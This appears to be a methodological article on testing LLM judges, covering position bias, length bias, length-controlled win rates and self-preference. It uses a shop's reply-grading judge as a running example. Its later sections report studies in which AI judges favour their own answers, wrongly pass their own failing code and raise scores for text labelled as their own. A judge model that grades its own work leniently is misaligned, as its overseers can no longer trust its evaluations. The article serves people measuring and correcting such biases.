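The spread of quality in the sample also affects correlations. Suppose the staff rate the clarity of replies from 0 to 100 without error, and their scores have a standard deviation of 12 points. The judge's scores equal the staff's plus a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points. The correlation is then 12 / √(12² + 10²), or about 0.77. If a new version of the assistant writes more uniform replies and the standard deviation of the staff's scores falls to 6, the correlation drops to 6 / √(6² + 10²), or about 0.51, even though the judge is as accurate as before.

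A high correlation is easier to reach on a sample that mixes unaided students, people working with AI and models of very different ability, as the German sample did, than on answers from one good model. This effect could explain a large part of the differences between the results in the table, but none of the studies tested how much.

The effect of expertise on agreement is less certain. In JUDGE-BENCH, models agreed more with non-experts than with experts, but the two groups mostly rated different datasets. Experts may have worked on harder material, or they may have noticed errors that the models and non-experts missed. The Polish result fits the second explanation, since the committee found faults in legal reasoning that GPT-4o overlooked. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to have experts and non-experts rate the same answers, then compare one judge's ratings with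 those of each group.

Which judge works best depends on the task. Shi and colleagues compared three judges with the same experts, and no judge was best at all three kinds of work. A newer or more expensive model is a reasonable first choice, but the staff still have to measure it on their own replies.

Both JUDGE-BENCH and the German exam study found lower agreement on text written by models. Models may make mistakes that other models tend to miss, or their fluent style may make errors harder to notice. The German study didn't test either explanation, although it found the drop with judges from several companies.

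### Where the shop's judge stands

The judge that used Chinese legal criteria is the best comparison for the shop's judge, because it also made yes/no decisions about written advice using experts' criteria. The shop's judge had higher percentage agreement (84% against 79.4%) but a lower kappa (0.41 against 0.589).

The reason is that agreement by chance was much more likely at the shop. Rearranging the formula for kappa gives the chance agreement behind any pair of published figures:

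*p*ₑ = (*p*ₒ − κ) / (1 − κ)

For the legal criteria, chance agreement is (0.794 − 0.589) / (1 − 0.589), or about 50%, as a roughly even split between met and unmet criteria would produce. At the shop, where the staff passed 80 of 100 replies, chance agreement was 73%.

The staff can also work out how often their judge would agree with them if half the replies were bad. It passed 95% of the good replies and caught 40% of the bad ones, so agreement would be (95% + 40%) / 2, or 67.5%, with a kappa of 0.35. On similar terms, the shop's judge is about 12 percentage points behind the legal one, mainly because it misses so many bad replies.

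The shop's kappa of 0.41 is still uncertain because it comes from only 100 replies. Its approximate 95% interval runs from 0.15 to 0.68. The legal judge's 0.589 is inside that interval, so the shop's judge could be equally good and have had an unlucky sample. The staff would learn more from labelling another hundred replies, with as many bad ones as they can find, than from another published comparison.

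The staff's agreement with each other can help them decide what to fix next. If the kappa between two of them is 0.45, the judge already agrees with them nearly as well as they agree with each other, and they need to settle their own disagreements before they change the prompt or the model. If it is 0.80, the criteria are clear enough to apply consistently, and the staff can focus on why the judge passes replies that they would both reject.

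## Testing for the influence of answer order and length

Suppose the shop wants to know whether a new version of its assistant writes clearer replies than the old one. A pairwise judge may prefer one reply because of its position in the prompt (position bias), or because it is longer, even though the extra words add nothing (verbosity bias). A judge can have either bias even if its kappa with the staff is good.

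### The swap test

To test for position bias, the shop has the judge compare each pair twice, with the replies in opposite orders. Call the new version A and the old one B. For 200 pairs, the results might look like this:

| Result over the two orders | Pairs |
|---|---|
| A wins both times | 90 |
| B wins both times | 60 |
| The first-placed reply wins both times | 40 |
| The second-placed reply wins both times | 10 |

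A wins 90 + 40 = 130 comparisons (65%) when it comes first and 90 + 10 = 100 (50%) when it comes second. A team that always put the new version first would report a clear improvement, and one that always put it second would report none. The average, 57.5%, gives both versions the same benefit from position.

The verdict reversed on 50 of the 200 pairs, so the flip rate is 25%. The first-placed reply's share of all 400 verdicts exceeds 50% by (40 − 10) / (2 × 200), or 7.5 percentage points, which is the net bias. If 25 reversals had favoured each position, the flip rate would still be 25% but the net bias would be zero.

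Some reversals are random, and the staff can measure how often these occur by running the same order twice. Random reversals should favour the two positions about equally, so a 40 to 10 split towards the first position is evidence of a real bias.

Many teams count every reversal as a tie, as Zheng and colleagues did. Here that gives 90 wins for A, 60 for B and 50 ties. A's win rate is again 57.5% if each tie counts as half a win, and 60% if ties are left out. The method keeps only preferences that hold in both orders, which is useful when the shop has to choose between two particular replies. But it hides the direction of the bias and discards any weak preference the judge had in the reversed pairs. It also treats two equally good replies the same as a good and a bad reply that the judge couldn't tell apart.

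Judging each pair once, in a random order, takes fewer judgments than judging it in both orders. Order bias then largely cancels out in the win rate but still affects individual verdicts.

### From the judges of 2023 to those of 2026

Studies in 2023, including one by Zheng and colleagues, found that judges often favoured the first answer. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) report that judges in earlier studies changed their verdict 25% to 50% of the time when the order of the answers was swapped. They tested 21 judges themselves in March and April 2026. On MT-Bench, the net bias was 0.2 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.4 for Claude Opus 4.6, 8.3 for GPT-5.4 and 19.2 for the small model Qwen 3 8B. Qwen was also the most repeatable judge in the study, so it made the same error almost every time. Norman and colleagues switched off the built-in reasoning of models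 such as GPT-5.4, and the results might differ with it on.

A judge with little order bias on one task can have much more on another. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a net bias of only 4.1 points on MT-Bench, but in *BayesJudge* (2026), which used news summaries, its verdict depended on the order for 908 pairs. It chose the second-placed summary in both orders for 794 of those pairs and the first-placed one in both orders for only one. The direction of the bias can also change between tasks. GPT-4o-mini strongly favoured the second-placed summary in *BayesJudge*, but in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), a small study, it chose the first-placed answer in most of its verdicts on 21 of 29 questions.

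The layout of the prompt may explain some of these differences. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026), four models summarised 200 science articles from the Guardian, each in about a tenth of the article's length. Four judges then compared all 1,200 pairs of summaries in both orders, with the article either before or after the summaries, and had to pick a winner each time. The table shows how often they reversed their verdict.

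| Judge | Article before the summaries | Article after the summaries |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 53% | 33% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 28% | 46% |
| GPT-5-mini | 27% | 49% |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 25% | 24% |

In seven of the eight combinations, the judges favoured the summary next to the article. When the article came before the summaries, DeepSeek-V3.1 chose the first-placed summary in both orders for 52% of pairs and the second-placed summary in both orders for 1%. When the article came after them, the model chose the first-placed summary in both orders for 7% of pairs and the second-placed summary for 26%.

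Not all of these reversals were due to position. In repeated runs of the same prompt, GPT-4o-mini changed about 2% of its verdicts, but GPT-5-mini and GPT-OSS-120b, which reason before they answer, changed 11% to 15%.

### Why close pairs are affected most

A simple model shows how the same bias can be harmless for one pair and decisive for another. Let *d* be how much better the judge finds A than B, and *b* the advantage of the first place. The probability that A wins is

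logistic(*d* + *b*) when A comes first, and logistic(*d* − *b*) when it comes second,

where logistic(*z*) = 1 / (1 + *e*⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a probability. Suppose *b* is 0.4. If the replies are equally good, *d* is 0, and A wins 60% of the time in first place and 40% in second. If A is much better and *d* is 3, it wins 97% and 93% of the time. The order effect has shrunk from 20 points to 4, although *b* is the same.

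*DIAL* (2026) builds on a model of this kind. It estimates the order effect from all the comparisons together, whereas the tie rule corrects one verdict at a time.

*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) cites an earlier study that found the strongest position bias when two answers were close in quality. Norman and colleagues found a median flip rate of 9% on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench, where the better answer is often hard to identify. GPT-4o-mini's rate rose from 13% on MT-Bench to 38% on JudgeBench, but Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro reversed their verdicts less often on JudgeBench, perhaps because its questions have correct answers and these judges could usually find them.

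Zarei and colleagues checked whether the pairs with reversed verdicts were more alike than the pairs with consistent ones. On a measure of similarity in meaning with a maximum of 1, the reversed pairs averaged 0.876 and the consistent pairs 0.868, a negligible difference. This doesn't contradict the model, because similar texts can differ greatly in quality, like the refund replies that promise 30 and 60 days.

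The shop should therefore expect the most trouble when it compares two successive versions of its assistant, because their replies will often be about equally clear.

### Allowing the judge to answer "equal"

Letting a judge answer "equal" means it doesn't have to choose between two equally good summaries, but it can also make the judge less consistent when their order is swapped. When Zarei and colleagues added this option, inconsistency rose in six of the eight combinations of judge and layout. They counted a pair as inconsistent if the judge chose the same position twice or answered "equal" in only one of the two orders.

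With the article first, GPT-5-mini's outright reversals fell from 27% to 13% of pairs when it was allowed to answer "equal". But for another 26%, it answered "equal" in one order and picked a winner in the other. In the same layout, DeepSeek-V3.1 answered "equal" on only one of 1,200 pairs, yet its reversals rose from 53% to 70%. Apparently, merely mentioning a tie changed which summary it chose.

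Letting the judge answer "equal" worked better as part of a longer procedure. The judge first wrote a separate analysis of each summary, covering four criteria, and then compared the two summaries on each criterion, with "equal" allowed. This produced 44% to 65% fewer inconsistent results than comparing them on each criterion without the analysis or the "equal" option.

Part of that gain reflects a poor starting point. With the article first, GPT-4o-mini was inconsistent on 74% of the forced comparisons by criterion and 36% with the full procedure, but only 28% when it made a single forced choice about overall quality. In the other seven combinations, the full procedure was more consistent than the single forced choice.

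Most of the consistent results were ties. The judges answered "equal" in both orders on 51% to 67% of the comparisons and named the same winner twice on only 9% to 29%. Zarei and colleagues collected no human ratings, so it is unknown whether people would also have judged the tied summaries equally good.

### The order of score options

A pointwise prompt contains only one reply, so there are no replies to swap, but it still lists the possible scores in some order. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues, 2026) tested whether that order matters. Six open models scored texts on a five-point scale, using ten orderings of the score descriptions. Each score appeared twice in each position, so a judge unaffected by order would choose the score in each position 20% of the time.

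On news summaries, GPT-OSS-20B chose the first score in the list 28% of the time and the last 17%. Gemma-3-27B did the opposite, choosing the first 12% of the time and the last 31%, and GPT-OSS-120B was close to even. The bias usually became stronger with only two options. In that case, Gemma-3-27B chose the position it favoured about 59% of the time, averaged over four datasets, compared with 50% for an unbiased judge. A yes/no judge like the shop's could have the same problem.

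Telling the judges to ignore the order hardly changed the bias. Adding a worked reference point for each end of the scale reduced it by about a third. Xu and colleagues also averaged the scores from several orderings, and these averages matched human ratings better than scores from the usual order in 8 of 12 combinations of judge and dataset. Most of the largest gains were for strongly biased judges. Random orderings worked about as well as carefully balanced ones, and three orderings gave roughly two-thirds of the improvement that ten did.

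The choice of order can matter even if the correlation with human ratings barely changes. When several models had answered the same prompt, using averaged scores instead of scores from the usual order changed which answer ranked best for 15% to 41% of prompts. Some of these changes may have come from ties, because averages can take values between whole numbers and so separate answers that had the same score.

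When one prompt asks for several scores, the criteria can affect each other's scores, and their order matters too. Qwen3.5-9B's average score for one quality of the summaries varied by 0.80 points out of 5 with the criterion's position in the list. Judging one criterion per call avoids both problems. To check whether the order of the verdicts matters, the shop can add a row to its criterion-change test that puts "No" before "Yes". The verdicts should stay the same.

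### Why a preference for length is hard to isolate

Under the shop's criterion, "You have 30 days from delivery" is a better answer than "You have 30 days", but it is also longer. A judge may prefer it because it specifies when the 30 days start, because it is longer, or for both reasons. Longer answers are often more complete, so counting how often the longer answer wins doesn't measure verbosity bias by itself.

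Before Zarei and colleagues enforced the length limit in their summary study, the longer summary won 74% of the pairs in which the judge picked a winner, and the winner was 13 to 14 words longer on average. After they had the models revise the summaries to nearly equal lengths, the slightly longer one won 57%. But the typical first draft from GLM-4.5-Air, one of the summarising models, was only 23% of the requested length. It probably left out important facts, which is a good reason to prefer a longer summary.

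Norman and colleagues found that the correlation between the difference in answer length and the verdict on MT-Bench was below 0.011 for all 21 judges. Studies from 2023 had attributed 20% to 40% of the variation in verdicts to such effects. Norman and colleagues caution that they used a single prompt and a single measure. A correlation near zero can also result from effects that cancel out, for example if a judge rewards padding in explanations but penalises it in short factual answers.

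Other studies try to hold quality constant. *AudioJudge* (2025) used pairs of spoken answers that people had rated as equally good, and every judge it tested tended to prefer the longer one. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) takes the judge's accuracy on pairs where the better answer is longer and subtracts its accuracy on pairs where the better answer is shorter. If the shop's judge picked the better reply 90% of the time when it was longer and 70% when it was shorter, the difference would be 20 points. This measure doesn't completely isolate the effect of length, since a reply that is better because it says more may be easier to recognise than one that is better because it is concise.

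### Padding and truncation tests

Researchers can separate length from content more directly by making the answer pairs themselves. In a padding test, they lengthen an answer without adding information, so a judge should not prefer the longer version. In a truncation test, they remove part of a complete answer, so the longer version is better.

The independent researcher Sadman Kabir Soumik ran both tests on five judges for *Judging the Judges* (April 2026), using models available between April and June 2025. For the padding test, Gemini 2.5 Flash expanded 50 answers from an average of 64 words to 178, with instructions not to add new facts. The length preference is the share of pairs in which the judge chose the longer answer minus the share in which it chose the shorter one. For the truncation test, Soumik cut 25 detailed answers to about 40% of their length.

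The table also shows how the length preference changed when the judge reasoned step by step before its verdict, and when a combined method added a five-part rubric and a swap test.

| Judge | Length preference, plain prompt | With reasoning | With combined method | Chose the complete answer, plain prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.46 | +0.56 | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.32 | 100% |
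| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 | +0.36 | 100% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 | +0.28 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 | +0.14 | 100% |

With the plain prompt, Llama, Gemini Pro and Gemini Flash preferred padded answers, while Claude slightly preferred the shorter ones. Claude's −0.12 is a difference of only six pairs out of 50, which could be due to chance. The preference for padding may be partly justified, because Gemini's additions could have made some answers easier to understand.

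All five judges usually recognised the complete answer in the truncation test. That result alone doesn't show that they are free of verbosity bias, because a judge that always chose the longer answer would score 100%. Such a judge would have a length preference of +1 in the padding test, which would reveal the bias.

Llama 3.3 70B clearly preferred padded answers here, but its length correlation was 0.001 in the tests by Norman and colleagues. Those tests used ordinary chatbot answers, which differ in many ways, while the pairs here were chosen so that little besides length could affect the verdict.

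The shop can adapt both tests to its pointwise judge. The staff take 50 replies they have already labelled and add a sentence to each that restates the customer's question. The correct verdicts stay the same, so any change in the judge's verdicts beyond ordinary variation is an effect of the padding. Then the staff delete the words "from delivery" from 50 correct replies, all of which should now fail.

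### Which remedies helped which judges

Soumik also tested whether remedies for bias made the judges agree better with reference labels. The study compared a plain prompt with eight alternatives on 400 human-labelled comparisons sampled from MT-Bench and 200 pairs of answers from LLMBar. In each LLMBar pair, one answer is clearly better but the other has superficially attractive features. The table shows agreement with the labels for the plain prompt and three of the remedies.

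| Judge and test set | Plain prompt | Swap, reversals as ties | Reasoning | Combined method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, MT-Bench | 66.0% | 66.7% | 66.2% | 65.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, MT-Bench | 58.0% | 58.8% | 65.2% | 69.5% |
| GPT-4o, MT-Bench | 65.0% | 66.5% | 65.4% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, MT-Bench | 65.0% | 68.0% | 66.0% | 69.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, MT-Bench | 63.5% | 68.2% | 65.5% | 71.0% |
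| Gemini 2.5 Pro, LLMBar | 83.5% | 76.0% | 83.5% | 76.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, LLMBar | 74.0% | 70.0% | 87.0% | 78.0% |
| GPT-4o, LLMBar | 73.4% | 62.3% | 76.4% | 65.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, LLMBar | 66.5% | 60.0% | 70.5% | 53.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, LLMBar | 80.0% | 78.5% | 83.0% | 81.0% |

On MT-Bench, the combined method clearly helped Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash and probably helped Llama. It made almost no difference to Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-4o. Reasoning was the safest choice across both sets because it never lowered agreement, although many of its gains were too small to distinguish from chance.

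Counting reversals as ties in the swap test helped slightly on MT-Bench but lowered every judge's accuracy on LLMBar. People had labelled 24% of the MT-Bench comparisons as ties, so these ties sometimes matched the human label. On LLMBar one answer is always better, so every tie is an error. If a judge reverses its verdict on 20% of LLMBar pairs, it gets half of those right in a single run, but the tie rule makes all of them wrong and accuracy falls by 10 points. Because the tie rule causes this loss, the shop can still swap the order and average the results.

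Soumik measured position bias separately with pairs of identical answers, and the net preference for either position was at most 0.04. This is limited evidence against position bias, because a judge can easily recognise identical texts as a tie and still be influenced by position when two answers differ slightly.

No remedy reduced the length preference of every judge. The combined method gave Claude its highest agreement on MT-Bench, but changed its length preference from −0.12 to +0.14. A team that adds reasoning to its prompt should therefore repeat the padding test. The padded and original replies should also have the same formatting, since all five judges preferred answers in Markdown (headings, bold text and lists) to the same content in plain prose, by 0.10 to 0.76.

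### Length-controlled win rates

A team can correct a judge's results instead of changing the judge. The best-known correction belongs to AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) showed how easily length could change the result. The baseline model, also a version of GPT-4 Turbo, had a win rate of 50% against its own answers. Telling it to be concise lowered the win rate to 22.9%, and asking for as much detail as possible raised it to 64.3%.

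Their correction fits a regression to the judge's verdicts. In simplified notation, the probability that model *m* beats the baseline is

P(*m* wins) = logistic(*q* + *h* + φ · tanh(Δ / *s*))

where *q* is the general difference in quality between the two models, *h* adjusts for the difficulty of the instruction, Δ is the difference in length, *s* is the standard deviation of that difference, and φ is the strength of the judge's response to length. The function tanh levels off, so each additional word has less effect once an answer is already much longer than the baseline's. After fitting the formula, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero and average the predicted win probabilities over all instructions. The result estimates how often the model would win if both answers had the same length.

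Suppose *q* + *h* is 0.2 for one of the shop's questions and the length term is 0.4. The predicted probability that the new version wins is logistic(0.6), or about 65%. Without the length term it is logistic(0.2), or about 55%.

The correction narrowed the range for the GPT-4 Turbo baseline from 22.9–64.3% to 41.9–51.6%. It also raised the correlation with Chatbot Arena's human ranking from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, although that increase could be due to chance (*p* = 0.07).

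The main objection is that the length term can also capture differences in real quality. If better answers are longer because they contain more useful information, the regression attributes part of their advantage to length and removes it. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) summarises the underlying argument that longer answers win mainly because they contain more information.

*Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) compared both kinds of win rate with human preferences for answers that GPT-4 wrote under different instructions.

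| GPT-4's answers | Human win rate | Judge, uncorrected | Judge, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written for higher quality | 66.7% | 70.2% | 49.4% |
| Written to be concise | 10.8% | 16.0% | 35.2% |

In both cases the uncorrected figure was much closer to the human one. People too may prefer longer answers for poor reasons, so these human win rates aren't a neutral measure of quality. But a team trying to predict people's choices would have done better without the correction here. The study's alternative is to compare each answer with a baseline answer of similar length. With this method, the judge's win rate for the higher-quality answers was 57.8% and the human win rate was 58.9%.

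The regression also needs every model to produce some long and some short answers, as *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out. If the shop's new version always writes longer replies than the old one, no pair shows what the judge would prefer at equal length, and the estimate depends on the assumed formula. The correction also doesn't remove all the influence of length. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), one model's length-controlled win rate still varied from 23% to 29% depending on how long it was told to make its answers.

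Whether the shop should correct for length depends on why the new version's replies are longer. If the extra length comes from explaining when the 30 days start, a correction would remove part of the improvement the shop wanted. If it comes only from repeating the customer's question and adding pleasantries, the correction is appropriate. The staff can find out by reading a few dozen pairs in which the longer reply won.

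## Testing whether the judge favours its own answers

Suppose the shop's assistant runs on one company's model, and the staff are considering a switch to another company's. If the judge comparing the two models' replies runs on the same model as the current assistant, self-preference would make that assistant look better than it is.

The judge might also choose its own model's replies because they are better, so a high win rate for that model is not enough to show bias. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) used questions with known answers and found that stronger models chose their own answers more often, but much of this preference was justified because those answers were better.

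### Separating bias from better answers

One way to separate the two is to compare the judge's choices with human verdicts. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024) did this in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, using visitors' votes from Chatbot Arena. The table covers pairs in which GPT-4 wrote one of the answers and also judged the pair.

| | GPT-4 chose its own answer | GPT-4 chose the other answer | Agreement with people |
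|---|---|---|---|
| People preferred GPT-4's answer | 1,852 | 108 | 94% |
| People preferred the other answer | 160 | 118 | 42% |

Wataoka and colleagues measure self-preference as the difference between the two agreement rates, which is 0.52 here. A judge that agreed with people equally often in both rows would score 0. GPT-4 had the highest score of the eight models studied, and three models had negative scores, meaning they undervalued their own answers.

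The 0.52 figure probably exaggerates GPT-4's bias. GPT-4 chose its own answer in 2,012 of the 2,238 pairs, and people chose GPT-4's answer in 1,960, a difference of only 2.3 percentage points. In the few pairs where people preferred the other answer, the two answers may often have been close in quality, and a second person would also have disagreed with the first on many of them.

Using known correct answers avoids the noise in human votes, but a judge that answered a question wrongly may still be unable to recognise the right answer, whoever wrote it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) controlled for this in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*. They took questions on which the judge's own answer was worse than a rival's and measured how likely the judge was to choose its own. They then replaced the judge's answer with another model's inferior answer and measured how likely the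 judge was to choose that. They counted only the difference between the two results as self-preference.

For example, Llama 3.1 8B chose its own inferior answers to general instructions 39% of the time and other models' inferior answers about 32% of the time, which leaves 7 points of self-preference. Over 37,448 comparisons, the control accounted for about 90% of the self-preference that earlier methods measured.

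The remaining 10% was unevenly spread. Llama 3.3 70B still showed 23 points of self-preference on multiple-choice knowledge questions, although the judge had answered only 58 of these incorrectly. Most of the models date from 2024 or earlier. For open-ended tasks, other language models decided which answer was worse.

### Self-preference in judges from 2026

With newer judges, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, kept each answer the same and changed the judge. Eight models answered 620 questions from practising US physicians, and each then ranked all eight answers to every question without seeing who had written them. For each answer,

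rank bias = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the answer's own model

Rank 1 is the best, so a positive result means the model ranked its own answer higher than the other judges did. On average, the models ranked their own answers 1.22 places higher.

| Judge | Rivals ranked below its own answer | Average rank of its answers, all judges | Rank bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.5% | 4.30 | 2.94 |
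| GPT-5.6 Terra | 93.7% | 3.37 | 2.22 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 73.7% | 3.92 | 1.24 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.4% | 1.89 | 0.97 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 30.2% | 6.52 | 0.73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.8% | 4.62 | 0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.8% | 4.39 | 0.65 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 18.8% | 6.99 | 0.32 |

Opus 5 appears to be the most biased judge in the first column partly because its answers were strong. The other judges also ranked them at about 2.0 on average. Both Qwen models placed their own weak answers higher than the other judges did, which the first column alone doesn't show. The rank bias of 0.97 for Opus 5 can't be compared directly with the 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol, because Opus 5 could move its answers up by only about one place and 0.97 is close to that maximum.

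Raw scores can also be misleading. GPT-5.6 Terra was a strict marker and gave its own answers 0.75 points out of 5 less than the other judges did, but it still favoured them, ranking them above nearly all their rivals.

These figures measure disagreement with the other judges, which may be wrong. For example, a model that favours detailed sources would both write well-sourced answers and score them highly, and physicians might share that preference. Ansari and colleagues had not completed their physician review, so the study can't show which judges were right.

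### Preference for related models

A judge can also favour other models from its own family, meaning models by the same developer. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) tested four families of open models. Each family's judge compared answers from every pair of families, in both orders. No judge was given its own answers, so any preference for its family had to be for other models in it.

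To test whether a judge favours its own family, Awuni and colleagues take one family's answers and compare the support they get from that family's judge with the support they get from the other three judges. Support is the share of comparisons won, with a tie counted as half a win. They show that subtracting a judge's average support for other families from its support for its own mostly measures which family writes the best answers, with a correlation of 0.95.

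| Family | Support from its own judge | Average support from other judges | Difference | Obvious calculation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 62% | 54% | 8 points | 16 points |
| Llama 3.1 | 54% | 51% | 3 points | 6 points |
| Gemma 2 | 54% | 46% | 8 points | 6 points |
| Yi 1.5 | 50% | 42% | 8 points | 0 points |

The obvious calculation makes Qwen look strongly biased and Yi unbiased, although both judges gave related models the same advantage. The effect also remained when Awuni and colleagues adjusted for human verdicts on about 250 of the pairs. The two human annotators agreed only moderately (Cohen's kappa 0.48), so small differences in quality could still explain part of the effect.

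Family preference may extend to models that different organisations have built on the same base model. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) tested models that judge text about images and found signs of mutual preference in nine of 12 combinations of models based on Qwen.

### Explicit criteria don't remove self-preference

Yes/no criteria with a definite answer might seem to leave no room for favouritism. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested this with criteria that a program can check, such as whether a text contains commas or whether code passes a test. They looked only at criteria that an answer had failed and calculated

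ratio = rate of false passes for the judge's own answers / average rate for unrelated models' answers

A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. On the code tests, GPT-5 wrongly passed 128 of its own 337 failures (38%), compared with an average of 1.9% for models from other families, which gives a ratio of 20. Most of the other 11 judges also had ratios above 1 on code, but usually below 2. On the simpler writing instructions, the ratios were mostly close to 1. GPT-5's was 1.47, but it had only 32 failures, and the 95% interval runs from 0.48 to 2.53.

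Part of the ratio of 20 could arise because GPT-5 is a strong programmer, whose remaining errors tend to be subtler than a weaker model's. On tests that both GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had failed, GPT-5's ratio fell to 5.5, which is still large. A model that misreads a problem when writing code may also misread it the same way when judging. For example, if the shop assistant's model treats a month as 30 days in the reply that promises "a month from delivery", a judge on the same model will probably accept the mistake, even if it has no preference for its own text.

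On HealthBench, the medical benchmark, GPT-5 gave itself about 4.6 points out of 100 more than expected from how it graded other models. The two Llama judges had ratios below 1, so they were stricter with their own answers. The reference verdicts here came from a majority vote of five language models, one from each family. When Pombal and colleagues left the judge's own family out of that vote, the ratio for GPT-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, rose from 1.00 to 1.26. Including a model from the judge's own family in the reference can therefore hide some of the judge's self-preference.

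Self-preference depended more on the form of the verdict than on whether the judge was given criteria. It was much stronger when judges chose between two answers than when they checked criteria or gave one overall score, and about equally strong in the last two cases. Similarly, when Ansari and colleagues removed their five criteria and asked only for a ranking, the average rank bias barely changed, from 1.22 to 1.26 places. The shop's pointwise judge is therefore less likely to favour its own answers than a pairwise one, but it still needs testing.

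### Possible causes

A judge may favour its own text because it recognises that text as its own. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, found that GPT-4 was 73.5% accurate at telling its own news summaries from those written by people and two other models. They then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on summaries of 500 articles to pick their own summary out of two, and both models reached more than 90% accuracy. Across the trained versions, the better a model recognised its own summaries, the more it preferred them.

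Panickssery and colleagues also trained versions on unrelated tasks, such as comparing length or counting vowels, and these followed the same trend. They present the experiment as evidence, but not proof, that recognition causes preference. Another explanation is that a model trained to choose between two summaries keeps making the same choice when the question changes from "Which is yours?" to "Which is better?". The unrelated tasks don't rule this out, because training on them could also affect the answers to both questions.

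Later studies had mixed results on whether judges' self-preference is linked to recognising their own answers. When Roytburg and colleagues repeated the summary experiment with their control, the self-preference disappeared. On one collection, GPT-4 chose its own inferior summaries 47% of the time and other models' inferior summaries about 70% of the time. But Pombal and colleagues found a link on the code tests, where the average ratio was 1.88 for answers that the judges identified as their own and 0.72 for those they didn't.

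The judge may instead favour familiar text, whoever wrote it. Wataoka and colleagues measured familiarity by perplexity, which is low when a model finds a text easy to predict. Most of the open models they tested chose low-perplexity answers more often than people did, and this preference was as strong for other models' answers as for their own. A model's own text usually has low perplexity for that model, so a judge could favour its own answers without recognising them. Wataoka and colleagues couldn't measure perplexity for GPT-4, the most biased judge in their study.

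Awuni and colleagues' results partly support this explanation. On average, judges assigned words in related models' answers about twice the probability they assigned words in other models' answers. Accounting for this difference reduced the estimated family effect by 61%. This doesn't prove that familiarity caused 61% of the effect, since the higher probabilities and the family effect could both result from something else the models share, such as similar standards for a good answer. Pombal and colleagues still found self-preference on code among the answers with the lowest perplexity, where the ratio was 1.48.

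Shared training data is a third possible cause. Developers often train a new model on text from an existing one. In a 2025 paper, Dawei Li and colleagues use the term "preference leakage" for the resulting problem, in which a judge can favour models trained on data it generated. This can happen even when the judge and the candidate come from different companies. Shared training data could also explain some of the preference within families, whose models probably have much of their data in common, but the family studies didn't vary the data to test this.

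### Labelling an answer as the judge's own

A label can change a judge's score even if the answer stays the same. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, August 2026) tested this. Ten models each chose sets of 20 story elements from the same list of 200 ready-made sentences, so the sets did not reflect the models' own writing styles. The models then rated all the sets from 1 to 7 on four qualities, including originality and coherence.

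Without labels, seven of the ten models gave their own sets higher average scores, but good sets got high scores from nearly every judge. Once Chae and colleagues accounted for each set's quality and each judge's strictness, the average self-preference was close to zero, excluding two judges that gave almost every set the same scores. With those two included, it was 0.18 points.

The prompt then labelled some sets as "your own selection" and others as the work of another language model, sometimes falsely. The table shows how far each judge's average score moved from its average without a label.

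| Judge | Labelled as its own | Labelled as another model's |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.44 | +0.10 (not significant) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.30 | −0.34 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +0.28 | −0.02 (not significant) |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | +0.18 | −0.44 |
| Kimi K2.6 | +0.15 | −0.39 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | +0.13 | −0.52 |
| Grok 4.3 | +0.13 | −0.20 |
| Mistral Large 3 | +0.08 | −0.27 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.02 (not significant) | −0.34 |
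| Llama 4 Maverick | −0.19 | −0.38 |

All ten judges gave higher scores under the "own" label than under the "other" label, by an average of 0.43 points. Scores did not measurably depend on who had actually chosen the set. In a second test with research proposals, the "own" label raised overall scores by 0.20 points out of 10 and novelty by 0.24, but lowered feasibility by 0.12.

Ansari and colleagues got a different result when they showed judges the name of the model behind each medical answer. The average rank bias fell slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 places. This may be because "your own selection" directly identifies the judge's own work, while a name such as "GPT-5.6 Sol" does so only if the judge knows its own name, but neither study tested this. Hiding the source is safer in both cases, because the source isn't relevant to whether a reply states the refund deadline correctly.

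### A self-preference test for the shop

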